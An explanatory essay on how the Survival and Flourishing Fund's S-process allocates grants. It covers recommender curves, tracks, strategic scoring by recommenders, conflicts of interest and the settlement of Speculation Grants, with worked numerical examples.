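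Some real applicants have probably been in W's position. In 2024 The Future Society received $97,000, Pour Demain $70,000 and History Lab $27,000, all from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. In 2025 the Synthetic Mean Recommender supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a research organisation. It recommended nothing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, perhaps because generous funding from the Freedom Track had already moved the institute along the average curve.

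Averaging only works if the recommenders' numbers are on a common scale. If B multiplied every value by ten, entering 80 for X and 100 for Z, A's opinions would hardly affect the simple average. X would get $47,000 and Z $53,000, close to the $44,000 and $56,000 that B would choose if directing the whole $100,000 alone.

The equal weighting that the Survival and Flourishing Fund used in 2025 prevents this. In the announcement for 2024, SFF mentions only an "equal weighted average", which may mean the same thing. SFF could equalise influence in several ways, and the results would differ. If it divided each list by its highest value, the worked example would not change, because A and B both have a highest value of 10. If it divided each list by the sum of its first-dollar values, Y would barely qualify for funding and get about $1,000.

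### How the tracks fit together

SFF has run the Freedom and Fairness Tracks alongside the Main Track since 2024. An organisation's recommended total is the sum of what the three tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender give it. In 2025, METR received $192,000 from the Main Track, $265,000 from the Freedom Track, $15,000 from the Fairness Track and $76,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, for a total of $548,000.

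The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives freedom and fairness their own smaller tracks, each with its own reviewers, because it thinks either value is hard to represent through a bipartisan consensus. SFF's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) calls a society fair when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life, and free when people can pursue their goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. SFF thinks everyone would benefit from both, but sees that the left or the right tends to champion one of them at a time. It says neither track is meant to support left-leaning or right-leaning causes in general.

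An enthusiastic recommender can already fund a project without any consensus, but only if they are on the panel. Six recommenders for the Main Track might include nobody who cares much about, say, how AI affects poor countries, and then no algorithm could bring that concern into the grants. The tracks guarantee that somebody with that concern is on a panel and has a budget.

Habryka has nonetheless left tracks out of Lightcone Commons because he considers them too opinionated for neutral infrastructure. This makes sense for a platform where any funder can bring their own evaluators. SFF appoints one panel each year, so it has to make such choices somehow.

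Applicants can flag their proposals for the Freedom Track, the Fairness Track or both, but recommenders on every track may evaluate any application that has qualified for the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledges that recommenders crossed between tracks so often in 2025 that the distinction lost much of its meaning. Applications flagged for the Freedom Track received $11.8 million from all sources, while the track alone directed $14 million, so at least $2.2 million of its money went to proposals that weren't flagged for it.

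The estimated budgets don't bind the tracks either, since SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2–4 million that year. A specialised track seems to add three people with a particular outlook to the round more than it reserves money for a subject.

The theme rounds that SFF added in 2026, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, are more fully separate. Each has its own recommenders, who see only that theme's applications, and the main round's totals exclude its money.

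This is why the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) warns that its grants "do not especially represent the 'average' opinion of the group". About nine-tenths of the money follows individual recommenders' lists, so one recommender's first choice can receive more than a group that everyone ranks second. The funder gives some recommenders more money to direct than others, and what each one gives depends partly on what the others have already funded. METR's $548,000 is therefore not a rating, and most recommenders may well have a higher opinion of a group that received $300,000.

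### The funder's final adjustments

The funder can still change the result after the simulation finishes, as Tallinn could in 2024 and 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lets funders use what they learned from the process to make grants that the process as a whole did not endorse. For example, a funder might read a recommender's notes on a project that narrowly missed being recommended and decide to fund it. Some recommended grants may not be made because they would be too difficult or slow to arrange.

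It is hard to tell how much Tallinn has used this freedom, because the published tables don't list adjustments separately. In those tables, the amounts from the three tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender add up to each organisation's total, apart from rounding.

Because the funders can overrule the simulation, its output is advice, as SFF intends. *SFF is very suboptimal*, an otherwise severe critique, credits SFF with keeping the giving responsive to the funders' views without handing large-scale power to anyone else. But this discretion also makes the grants less predictable. A recommender who has spent weeks on the curves doesn't know how much money they will steer or whether the resulting grants will stand, and applicants know even less.

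Adjustments are more complicated when a round has several funders, because if two of them are funding the same grant and one withdraws, the other has to pay more or let the grant shrink. On Lightcone Commons, whenever one funder makes a change, all the others get a chance to respond, and the round closes only when each has approved their final grants. If the funders keep reacting to each other's changes without settling, Habryka will try to arrange a compromise or, as a last resort, remove a funder from the round.

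## Disagreement, harmful grants and strategic scoring

The S-process app gives recommenders no way to record that a grant would do harm. A curve cannot go below zero, so a recommender who thinks a project is useless and one who thinks it is dangerous both enter zero. If a third recommender puts the project at the top of their list, it still gets money. A dangerous project can hurt people who had no say in it, while a useless one only wastes the donor's money.

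### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. Suppose several people want only the common good, and any one of them can take a step that would affect them all. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because one person who overestimates its value is enough. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

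As a rough illustration, suppose a project is harmful and each recommender has a one-in-ten chance of mistaking it for an excellent one. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one of six recommenders makes this mistake, and a 72% chance with twelve. The chance that a majority of six make it is about 0.1%. In practice the effect is weaker, because recommenders talk to one another, and a mistaken recommender must also rank the project high enough for the money they direct to reach it. Still, a larger panel brings in more good and bad ideas, since one recommender's support can be enough to fund either.

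Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. Members of a group can follow it by talking before anyone acts, deciding jointly or deferring to the others. Applied strictly, the principle would turn the S-process back into a committee. It is also doubtful that conformity generally does more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

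Mowshowitz thinks society has far too many prohibitions and would normally side with the lone actor. But after the 2021 round, he thought the S-process favored lone actors to an extreme, because it could easily fund projects that the panel as a whole considered very harmful.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who know they can be wrong suffer less from the unilateralist's curse. A recommender who is alone in liking a project can take that as a warning and lower their curve. But the warning is weak in the S-process. The other recommenders may have entered zero because they hardly looked at the project, it falls outside their field, or they think it will do damage, and their curves look the same in each case. The recommender has to read their notes or ask them to find out the reason.

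### Persuasion, the ultimatum and the veto

In 2021, recommenders relied mainly on persuasion to stop grants they thought harmful. The software flagged disagreements that might be worth discussing, and recommenders took each other's worries seriously even when they were free to ignore them. Several organisations that someone initially wanted to fund seemed harmful to others, and many of these received no money. Persuasion worked less well when the objections were unfamiliar. Mowshowitz found it very frustrating to explain some of the harms he saw, and one colleague said he always raised concerns they would never have anticipated.

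The panel also had what Mowshowitz calls the ultimatum, a last resort for extreme cases, but nobody used it. He believes somebody would have used it if one particular organisation had been about to receive money, and possibly for one or two others, but he didn't know whether it would have worked.

The round began with a third tool, a veto over publicity. If any recommender objected to a grant, the organisation would still get the money, but SFF would leave the grant off its public list. Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to veto publicity for one grant, and for two more if the organisations, which narrowly missed funding, had received it. But a recommender who could veto a grant's publicity and didn't would seem to have endorsed the grant. Other recommenders had also noticed this problem, and the recommenders agreed unanimously to give up the veto. This was probably better for outsiders too,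 since the veto would have hidden the most disputed grants without stopping them.

SFF's managers can also exclude applicants. In 2026 Habryka told Chen about a recent SFF policy that permanently barred anyone who did anything resembling advocacy of violence, even through a fictional character in a joke. Habryka, who was about to launch a competing platform, thought such rules made people afraid to speak. *Lightcone Commons*, by contrast, gives neither funders nor evaluators a way to block anyone else's grant. Habryka reasons that people with very different worldviews can criticise each other's plans and still share the cost of what they agree on.

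### Asterisks on the public list

By 2025 SFF was labelling disputed grants instead of hiding them. One asterisk after an organisation's name shows that a recommender wished to publicly disendorse the recommendation, and two show that at least two did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund put asterisks on two entries that year:

| Organisation | Asterisks | Main Track | Freedom Track | Synthetic Mean Recommender | Total |
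|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovelle Bio | 2 | $559,000 | $0 | $108,000 | $667,000 |
| Zig Zag Technology | 1 | $0 | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

Together they make up about 2% of the money recommended. This may mean serious disagreement was rare, or that recommenders were reluctant to publicly disown a colleague's choice. SFF doesn't publish the objectors' names or reasons, so other donors who see the asterisks learn only that there was a dispute.

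Ovelle Bio's $108,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender shows how little opposition counts in the simulation. The average includes the curves of the recommenders who disowned the grant, but the lowest value they could enter was zero, the same as a recommender with no interest would enter. Suppose two of twelve recommenders give a project a first-dollar value of 10 and the other ten enter zero. The average is about 1.7. If two of those ten could enter −10, the average would be zero.

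Tallinn made the final decision on both grants and could have removed them. He is therefore the strongest check on a harmful grant, but only if he hears the objection and agrees with it.

### Letting somebody else pay

Recommenders who agree about a project can also distort the results, because each would prefer someone else to pay for it. Mowshowitz noticed in 2021 that when several people wanted to fund the same organisation, the one who paid for it had less left for their other priorities.

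As in the earlier example, A and B take turns and direct $50,000 each. A still values the first dollar to X at 10 and the first dollar to Y at 6. B still values the first dollar to Z at 10 and the first dollar to Y at zero, but suppose B now truly values the first dollar to X at 12. All the lines reach zero at $100,000.

If B enters 12, X gets about $48,000, Y $14,000 and Z $38,000. If B enters 8, as in the earlier example, the grants are $44,000, $6,000 and $50,000. The honest entry, 12, therefore gives Z about $12,000 less, and most of that money goes to Y, which B thinks worthless.

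B's gifts to X also move X along A's curve, so A turns to Y sooner. An honest B gives X about $12,000, but X ends up only about $4,500 better off than if B had given it nothing. The other $7,500 in effect goes to Y.

The area under B's true curves measures how good each result is for B. An organisation with a first-dollar value of v that receives x thousand dollars contributes v(x − x²/200), so B gets 747 from entering 12 and 785 from entering 8, a gain of about 5%. Any entry for X from zero up to about 8.9 gives the same 785, so B doesn't need to tell a big lie.

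A can do the same thing. The next table shows what happens when one or both enter zero for X. The last two columns use each recommender's true curves and have no common unit, so A's numbers can't be compared with B's.

| Who hides their interest in X | X | Y | Z | Total good by A's curves | Total good by B's curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $48,000 | $14,000 | $38,000 | 443 | 747 |
| Only B | $44,000 | $6,000 | $50,000 | 378 | 785 |
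| Only A | $32,000 | $50,000 | $18,000 | 493 | 486 |
| Both | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 225 | 375 |

Each gains by hiding if the other is honest, but if both hide, their shared favourite gets nothing and both do far worse than if both were honest. Game theorists call this "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

Whether understating a score helps therefore depends on what the other recommender does. Suppose B enters 8 and A, unexpectedly, gives X nothing. B's total is then 461, compared with 486 for an honest score. Since B could gain 38 or lose 25, understating X raises B's expected total only if B thinks there is at least a 40% chance that A will fund X as expected. That chance may be hard to judge early in a round, but it gets easier as the likely grants become clear. Some uncertainty remains because the funder chooses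 how much each recommender directs only at the end.

B would still gain by lying if A and B split the cost of grants, which is how Habryka describes the process. With the same true values, an honest B gets only 710, because B now pays half the cost of most of X's grant and frees still more of A's money for Y. Entering 8 raises B's total to 749, and entering zero raises it to 785. B therefore gains more from lying than when they take turns, but to get the full gain B must deny any interest in X, which should be easier for others to notice.

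### When honest scores still underfund a shared favourite

Economists have studied the same incentive among ordinary donors. *Funding Public Goods via Best-Response Dynamics* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) considers donors who each divide a fixed sum among charities. In one example, two donors have 6 units of money each. The first cares equally about charities a and b, and the second about b and c. A donor's satisfaction is the product of the amounts their two charities receive. If both split their money evenly, b gets 6 units, a and c get 3 each, and each donor's satisfaction is 18. Either donor can increase their own satisfaction by moving a unit from b to their other charity, because the other donor is still supporting b. Once both have done so, every charity has 4 units and each donor's satisfaction falls to 16.

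SFF's recommenders are in a somewhat different position, because they submit curves and a computer makes the gifts. The shared running totals include what others have given, but they don't remove the shortfall at b. In the X, Y, Z example with honest scores, moving $10,000 each from Y and Z to X would raise A's total from 443 to 472 and B's from 747 to 780. The simulation doesn't find this improvement because it has no way for one recommender to give more to X on the condition that the other does too.

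Brandt and colleagues also prove that no such improvement remains if each donor's satisfaction depends only on which of their charities is worst funded relative to its importance. This result doesn't apply to SFF, because its curves let a large grant to one organisation make up for a small grant to another.

### Negative scores and shared favourites first

After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative numbers for harmful projects and showing these prominently to the other recommenders. Each of them would then choose how to respond, and the app would distinguish between those who had been persuaded that the project was harmful and those who still disagreed but were making allowance for the objector's opinion.

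This would fix the ambiguity of zero. Letting the simulation subtract negative scores automatically would be riskier, since one recommender's −5 has no fixed relation to another's 10, and an objector could enter a larger negative number. Someone might also call a project harmful just to redirect a colleague's money. In the example, B thinks Y is worthless but harmless. If B could block Y by calling it harmful, A would have to spend everything on X, and B's total would rise from 747 to about 826 with an otherwise honest list. That is a larger gain than B could get by hiding an interest in X. Visible scores with no automatic effect avoid most of this, though they leave the group dependent on persuasion.

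The other suggestion was for SFF to first fund the organisations that most recommenders would support if they controlled the whole budget, and then give each recommender their own share. Recommenders would then not have to worry that supporting an obvious choice would use up money they wanted for something else.

Funding shared choices first works badly with only two recommenders. Given the whole $100,000, A would put $62,500 into X and an honest B would put in about $54,500, so both support at least $54,500. If SFF pays that first and divides the rest equally, Y and Z get about $23,000 each. B's total falls to 677, but B could still get 785 by entering zero for X, because X would no longer count as a shared choice. The idea looks better with six recommenders. If four or five others would fund X anyway, B's score hardly affects whether X gets its money, so B has little reason to lie. However,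 funding the majority's choices first would leave less money for recommenders with unusual views to direct.

Mowshowitz said the mathematical solutions he had tried to devise all had "horrible strategic incentive issues". They also didn't address critics who were not on the panel that year. SFF seems to have adopted neither suggestion, since Mowshowitz says the core process has stayed the same, though the Synthetic Mean Recommender does a little of what the second suggestion was meant to do.

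### How honest recommenders have been

A participant in an earlier round, summarising the S-process from memory, listed as one advantage that evaluators have less incentive to be dishonest than in other systems. This is plausible for the most obvious kind of cheating, in which evaluators exaggerate all their scores. Doing so helps an evaluator in a system that adds up scores, but in the S-process it has no effect on how that evaluator's own share is spent. Some incentive to be dishonest remains, however, as B's 8 shows.

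Most of the evidence about how panel members behaved comes from Mowshowitz. He reports that everyone in 2021 was trying to cooperate rather than play strategically, despite many opportunities for strategy. He had decided to trust the process as far as possible and thought the others had too. He was most tempted to act strategically when someone else was considering a project he thought harmful. This is one participant's impression of a panel of six, and he could easily have missed a colleague deliberately understating a project's value. His account is still some evidence of cooperation, because he criticised much else about the round and had no obvious reason to flatter the panel on this point.

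Recommenders also have selfish reasons not to game the system. The funder can reduce the share of anyone who does it too much, and SFF can decline to invite them again. After four rounds, Mowshowitz still thought people could game the system somewhat, but only in obvious ways. He credited SFF with getting everyone to coordinate against gaming and with excluding those who tried it.

In the conversation with Chen, Habryka warns specifically about recommenders who avoid ranking an organisation highly because they expect somebody else to fund it, as B does. He wants the funder to take some responsibility for catching this, which is partly why he values the rule that the funder moves last.

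Strategic scoring may be harder to catch than Mowshowitz suggests. A funder would have to notice that a recommender's notes are more favorable than their curve, and there are innocent reasons for such a gap. Mowshowitz legitimately assigned a low value to large grants to METR because it had other donors, and SFF's running total doesn't count money that outside donors have yet to give. Making the same deduction for another recommender's gifts is a mistake or a trick, because the simulation will count those gifts. A newcomer could easily confuse the two cases.

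Confusion of this general kind does happen. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the $1.7 million limit was one of several cases in 2026 where a recommender's curves clearly misrepresented their views, apparently through misunderstanding. A funder looking for strategic scoring would first have to rule out such errors. The simplest way would be to ask the recommender what they think the organisation would do with another $100,000.

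## Who judges, how a round runs and what applicants learn to do

Recommenders' limited time helps explain their mistakes with the curves. For the 2026 round, SFF expected each recommender to work about 30 hours, and more than 200 applications had passed the first screening. Recommenders do this alongside their usual work, and some of the panel is new each year.

### Choosing the panel

Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Tallinn created SFF largely so that he could credibly tell people his donations were out of his hands, and would not have to wonder whether everyone he talked to was trying to raise money. His donations are only partly out of his hands, since he still makes the final decision on every grant, but somebody who wants his money usually has to persuade a recommender first.

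In 2021 Tallinn, with some input from the other funders, listed people he thought would make good recommenders and asked whether they wanted to take part. He then chose six of them, partly at random and partly by a few rules of thumb, such as having a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning members. The randomness made it harder for applicants to know in advance whom to court.

In 2026 SFF drew up the list with the funders and sent the invitations. It also asked the public to suggest candidates, partly because the new theme rounds needed people who knew about subjects such as brain preservation and animal welfare.

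SFF tells rejected applicants that they will probably have different reviewers next time, which seems truer of the Main Track than of the smaller tracks. Six of the twelve recommenders in 2024 let SFF publish their names, and three of those six returned in 2025: Mowshowitz and Nell Watson on the Freedom Track, and Irene Solaiman on the Fairness Track. At least two of the three Freedom Track recommenders were therefore the same in both years. None of the three named Main Track recommenders from 2024 was named again in 2025, but one of them, the writer Scott Alexander, announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate the 2026 round. The overlap may be larger, since some recommenders stay anonymous.

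### From the first skim to the locked scores

Applications for the 2026 Main Round were due on April 22. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce the recommendations in September and expected applicants to have their money by the end of the year. Late applications had to wait for the next round, whereas in 2021 the panel could choose to consider late ones.

Recommenders must skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but they don't have to evaluate it fully. They may also read applications without one and add them to the round, which SFF calls whitelisting and describes as rare. They can also invite organisations to apply. In 2021 Mowshowitz brought in one applicant, Emergent Ventures India, after realising this was allowed.

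The 2021 panel held three meetings and an optional extra one. At the first, the members dealt with conflicts of interest, went over the fund's goals and said which organisations they wanted to investigate. Everyone then entered a first set of curves. At the later meetings, they voted on which discussions would be most valuable and revised their curves. By the last meeting, they were mostly discussing changes that could still affect a grant, and their scores were locked when it ended. In 2026, too, recommenders could change nothing after the final meeting.

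In 2024 recommenders met three or four times, for three hours each time, and only with the members of their own track and the people running the process. Mowshowitz found this isolating. He could discuss the applications with only two other people, which made it hard to divide up more than a hundred of them. The three also had to work out what their Freedom Track was for. Mowshowitz asked how much weight to give freedom, and the answer was some, but not to the exclusion of everything else. Few applicants had a strong argument about freedom, so he considered all the applications and moved those few up his list.

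### Nine minutes per application

Thirty hours divided among 200 applications is nine minutes each. If the 30 hours include meetings as long as those in 2024, the meetings take 9 to 12 hours and the average drops to about six minutes per application. At that rate, a 45-minute phone call with one applicant uses up the time for seven others.

Each recommender also directs much more money than a few years ago. Mowshowitz put the amount at around $1 million per person in 2024. The three members of the Freedom Track directed a total of $3.3 million that year and $14 million in 2025, or about $4.7 million each. Shapira expected recommenders to direct roughly $3–4 million each in 2026. A recommender who kept to 30 hours would then direct at least $100,000 an hour.

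Mowshowitz has always spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and he assumed in 2024 that most of his colleagues had also exceeded their commitment. But even 90 hours would allow less than half an hour per application. He started the 2026 round familiar with the process and many of the applicants, and still felt "starved for time". He blames this partly on the procedure, which made recommenders return to every application several times and do much of their work in small pieces.

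Recommenders therefore have to limit the time they spend on each application. In 2024 Mowshowitz usually read an application once, looked at some of the attached documents and stopped there. He contacted applicants or people who might know them only when a project looked promising. He already had more outstanding projects than he could fund, so an applicant who didn't quickly stand out had little chance of a second look. He later apologised to applicants who might have convinced him if he had had more time.

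The problem predates the surge in applications. Mowshowitz reported that in 2021 several applicants got six- or seven-figure grants with remarkably little evidence behind them. Usually only one recommender investigated an organisation, for a few hours at most, and the rest relied heavily on impressions they already had. He suggested that assistants should investigate every applicant before the panel began, put the facts into a common format and check the recommenders' notes for mistakes. He worried most that this would favour whatever an assistant could easily assess.

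AI models can now do some of this work. Mowshowitz had some help from Claude in 2024, and he reports that the better tools of 2026 helped a lot and that more improvements would be easy to make. But the tools didn't make up for the number of applications, and he thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field, and Mowshowitz plans to do so. It also pays them 2% of the money they direct. On $4 million that would be $80,000, which could pay for far more than 30 hours of work. But the fee gives evaluators a reason to direct money that they might otherwise advise the funder to keep.

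Requiring SFF's recommenders to skim every application has one advantage, because an applicant needs only one enthusiastic recommender. Suppose a quick reading gives each of twelve recommenders an independent 5% chance of becoming enthusiastic. The applicant then has a 46% chance of winning over at least one of them. If only three specialists read the application, the extra time would probably help them spot good projects, but each would need a 19% chance of becoming enthusiastic to give the applicant the same odds.

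### Why it helps to be known

In 2024 Mowshowitz felt most confident about a grant when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake, such as someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it, or an impressive achievement by the applicant that he could check himself. This is a sensible way to use nine minutes, but a stranger with an equally good project might need an hour of his attention to inspire the same confidence, and would rarely get it. Mowshowitz admits that this favours insiders. He tried to correct for it but doubted that he had done enough.

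Insiders also know that the round exists and what recommenders look for, and recommenders expect them to avoid anything that would make people uncomfortable. In 2021 Mowshowitz saw these advantages favour effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. SFF has no formal connection to the movement, but most of the panel thought in its terms, and organisations that openly identified with it received more than half of the $9.6 million.

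Outsiders who fail also learn little from the experience, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives feedback only to applicants it recommends for funding.

Who counts as an insider depends partly on the panel. In 2024 the Fairness Track directed $1.87 million of its $2.26 million to eight applicants for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists no Speculation Grant. They included research groups at Brown University, the University of Rhode Island and the University of California, Berkeley, and neither of the other two tracks recommended anything for any of the eight. The track's members must have looked beyond the applications that passed the usual screening, and they may have invited some of these groups themselves. A different panel can therefore reach applicants SFF's usual circle would miss, although they may simply be better known to the new panel. In 2025, however, nearly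 all of the track's money went to applicants with Speculation Grants.

Some recommenders look for applicants they don't know. In April 2026, Shapira invited applications from anybody with an idea, including people who had never run a charity. Shapira also offered to check applicants' project descriptions for clarity before they applied. An offer like this helps people with no contacts on the panel, as long as they hear about it.

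### Conflicts of interest

Recommenders who know a field well usually know the people in it, and some have worked with them. In 2021 the recommenders reviewed the list of applicants before their first meeting and declared any conflicts of interest. The panel then voted on each conflict. A recommender with a conflict couldn't fund the organisation or take part in discussing it, except to answer questions.

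Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from two applications that year. He agreed that this was necessary for the Median Foundation but was less sure about Lightcone, which he believes lost a decent amount of money as a result. The loss from a recusal is often smaller than it seems, because other recommenders can fund the organisation instead. But an applicant with only one strong supporter may lose nearly all the funding it would have received. Mowshowitz therefore advised applicants to associate with insiders without getting close enough to create a conflict of interest.

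He still has ties to Lightcone. In his 2025 guide for donors, Mowshowitz ranks it first among the organisations he covers, and discloses that he has known everyone involved for a long time. He also sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, which used to be Lightcone's umbrella organisation.

SFF doesn't publish what each recommender gave, but its lists show how much organisations received from tracks on which somebody with a connection to them sat:

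| Recommender | Organisation | From the recommender's own track | Total recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, Freedom Track 2024 | Lightcone Infrastructure | $28,000 | $513,500 |
| Mowshowitz, Freedom Track 2025 | Lightcone Infrastructure | $26,000 | $1,311,000 |
| Mowshowitz, Freedom Track 2024 | Balsa Policy Institute, which he leads | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, Main Track 2025 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which they lead | $46,000 | $1,607,000 |

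In three of the four cases, nearly all the money came from elsewhere, as expected if the 2021 rule still applied. Balsa's grant was small but came entirely from the Freedom Track. If the rule did still apply, that money must have come from one or both of Mowshowitz's two colleagues. They may simply have liked Balsa's work, which aims to repeal an American shipping law, but in a group of three it could be awkward to give a colleague's charity nothing.

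Recusal also can't prevent a recommender from helping an organisation indirectly. In the earlier example, A and B take turns and direct $50,000 each. A cares about X and Y, and B cares about X and Z. Suppose B now runs Y, so B can't fund it, and B values the first dollar to X at 8. If B enters that value honestly, Y gets $6,000. If B enters 12 instead, B pays for more of X, A has more money left, and Y gets $14,000. B would have to know A's preferences fairly well to plan this, and Z would get $12,000 less.

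Oliver Habryka has several roles that could conflict. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) credits him as one of the three people who developed the S-process. He was a recommender in 2021, and Shapira lists him as a Speculator for 2026. He also leads Lightcone, whose recommended funding more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. According to SFF, Lightcone was also the receiving charity for another $1.2 million in 2025 meant for four other projects. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund, where Habryka helped to choose grants, received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF in 2021.

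The main safeguards are the recusal rule and the funder's control over the panel and the final grants. Outsiders can also see what Lightcone receives. These safeguards should work reasonably well against a recommender who tries to fund themselves, but less well against the influence of friendships and shared habits. Many people who know AI safety well read LessWrong, which Lightcone runs, or have been to events at Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley. Mowshowitz publishes on LessWrong and has enjoyed several conferences at Lighthaven. That experience could bias him, but it's also how he knows that both are good, and SFF could hardly find a well-informed panel without such connections.

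### What applicants learned to do

After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz published ten points of advice for applicants. He made clear that he was describing what worked, not how he wanted applicants to behave. His first point was to apply, because applying took little effort and the average grant was large. He then advised asking for a lot of money, which the straight-line curves rewarded, and having a credible plan for spending it. Most of the other points were about avoiding rejection. He advised applicants to have an easily understood story about their impact that fitted an existing category, look competent, associate with insiders, avoid obvious potential harms and not be caught lying.

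This advice suited a year in which the panel had more money than good applicants. An applicant only had to convince one recommender that a grant was better than keeping the money, so recommenders mostly looked for reasons to say no. Mowshowitz noticed that a generic plan to write AI policy papers or gain influence could pass easily because people recognised it as the kind of work that does some good. A riskier project had more trouble, since its founders often had no earlier successes to show.

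The warning about lying came from a real case, in which an organisation based its claims of impact on a faulty calculation and didn't correct them after somebody pointed out the problem. It still got a lot of money, but probably substantially less than it would have otherwise. Honesty could also hurt an applicant's chances. The Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, told Mowshowitz that it wasn't trying to do what he most hoped for, such as allowing medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He praised the answer but placed the institute among the applicants whose work didn't fit the fund's mission.

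Publishing the advice made it easier to imitate a strong application. But Mowshowitz thought secrecy would have been worse, because insiders would have known how the process worked anyway.

By 2024 many applicants were doing what Mowshowitz had described, asking for large sums and telling clear stories that linked them to credible people and seemed to have no downside. Besides adjusting for the size of requests, he tried to give more weight to organisations whose work was hard to explain to other donors, which partly offset the advantage of a familiar story. Connections to insiders were harder to discount, because a recommendation from someone he trusted was also among the best evidence he had.

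Several other recommenders paid close attention to salaries and expenses, whereas Mowshowitz worries more that charities pay too little, since people working on AI safety could often earn far more at an AI company. In both 2024 and 2025 he gave low priority to programmes that train new researchers, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour them. An applicant who doesn't know who will be on the panel can't adapt to all these preferences.

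The shortage of money probably changed the incentives more than any of these corrections did. Once recommenders could no longer fund all their favourites, a safe proposal that nobody had reason to oppose was no longer enough, and an applicant had to excite at least one recommender.

Correcting for tactics also risks punishing honest applicants. By 2024 nearly everyone was planning to grow, and a group that could use three times its current budget well looked much like one that had merely read the advice. A recommender could try to tell them apart by asking what each would do with the extra money, but few applicants got a phone call. Mowshowitz also argues that regular fundraising makes people less productive and less ambitious, because they must keep making their work look good to funders, and that this has already done great damage to academic science.

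In 2026 Shapira's main tip was simpler and repeated recent advice from Mowshowitz that applicants should explain exactly what the project does in their opening lines. A surprising number don't, so a recommender with nine minutes per application might spend three of them finding out what the project is.

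## Speculation Grants and Matching Pledges

SFF introduced Speculation Grants in 2022 and Matching Pledges in 2025. Speculators screen applications before the recommenders read them, and recipients with a Matching Pledge have to raise outside money after the round.

### From application to early payment

SFF began with about 20 volunteers and a combined budget of $4 million, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025, about 40 Speculators had some $20 million, or roughly $500,000 each, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. Shapira also counted about 40 in 2026 but put each budget at around $250,000, or about $10 million in total. The budgets may have shrunk, or Shapira's figure may be imprecise.

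Tallinn pays for all the grants, and he or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators. The Speculators never receive the money. A Speculator's budget is a spreadsheet entry recording how much SFF plans to give on that person's advice.

A grant goes through these steps:

1. The applicant fills in SFF's usual form, which serves both as a request for a Speculation Grant and as an application to the next round. Urgent cases still need a full application.
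2. Any Speculator who likes the project can approve an amount, sometimes within a week, and then tells the other Speculators. SFF sets no date by which an applicant will get an answer.
3. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.
4. To count for the current round, the approval must come no later than two weeks after the application deadline. For the 2026 Main Round the last day was May 6. A later approval counts for the next round.
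5. When the round ends, SFF subtracts the early grant from the new recommendation and adjusts the Speculator's budget.

Speculation grants reflect individual tastes because no committee has to agree on them. Eight of the 24 early grants SFF lists went to programmes that teach young people mathematics, science or programming, including a maths circle in Oregon and a foundation in Ghana. However, a Speculator who follows personal taste may run out of budget, because the budget recovers only if the next panel of recommenders thinks well of the grants.

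### How impact futures settle

SFF records each Speculation Grant as an "impact future", named after the futures contracts that traders settle at a later price. For an impact future, the recommenders' curves determine that price. In SFF's example, a Speculator, Alice, grants $50,000 of her $200,000 budget to the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000.

After the next round, SFF runs the simulator in a special mode to measure how much the recommenders valued Beta's first $50,000. The most valuable dollar that Tallinn grants in the round counts as $1, and every other dollar counts for less. Suppose the top value on the combined curves is 10, and Beta's curve falls in a straight line from 8 to 6 over the first $50,000. The average is 7, so the grant is worth $35,000 on this scale. If Alice is also a recommender, SFF leaves her curves out of the calculation. It also removes the option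 to hold money for later.

Tallinn then chooses a total settlement budget, and SFF divides it among the Speculators in proportion to the value of their grants. If Alice made one grant, the formula is

new budget = old budget − grant + settlement budget × (value of her grant ÷ value of all Speculation Grants)

In SFF's example, Beta's grant has a value of $33,000, and the settlement budget is three times the total value of all the grants. Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, so her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

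Alice's result also depends on how well the other Speculators did. Suppose three Speculators grant $50,000 each, and the grants turn out to be worth $40,000, $30,000 and $10,000. If Tallinn returns the $150,000 they spent, they get back $75,000, about $56,000 and about $19,000. The programme as a whole grows if he returns more than they spent and shrinks if he returns less.

The formula slightly favours small grants because the curves fall as funding increases. With the curve above, a $10,000 grant to Beta is worth 78 cents per dollar, and a $50,000 grant is worth 70 cents per dollar. Speculators often give small amounts, and 43 of the 82 Speculation Grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list were for $40,000 or less. A likelier reason than the formula is that many Speculators just want to get an application into the round and let the recommenders decide how much it should receive.

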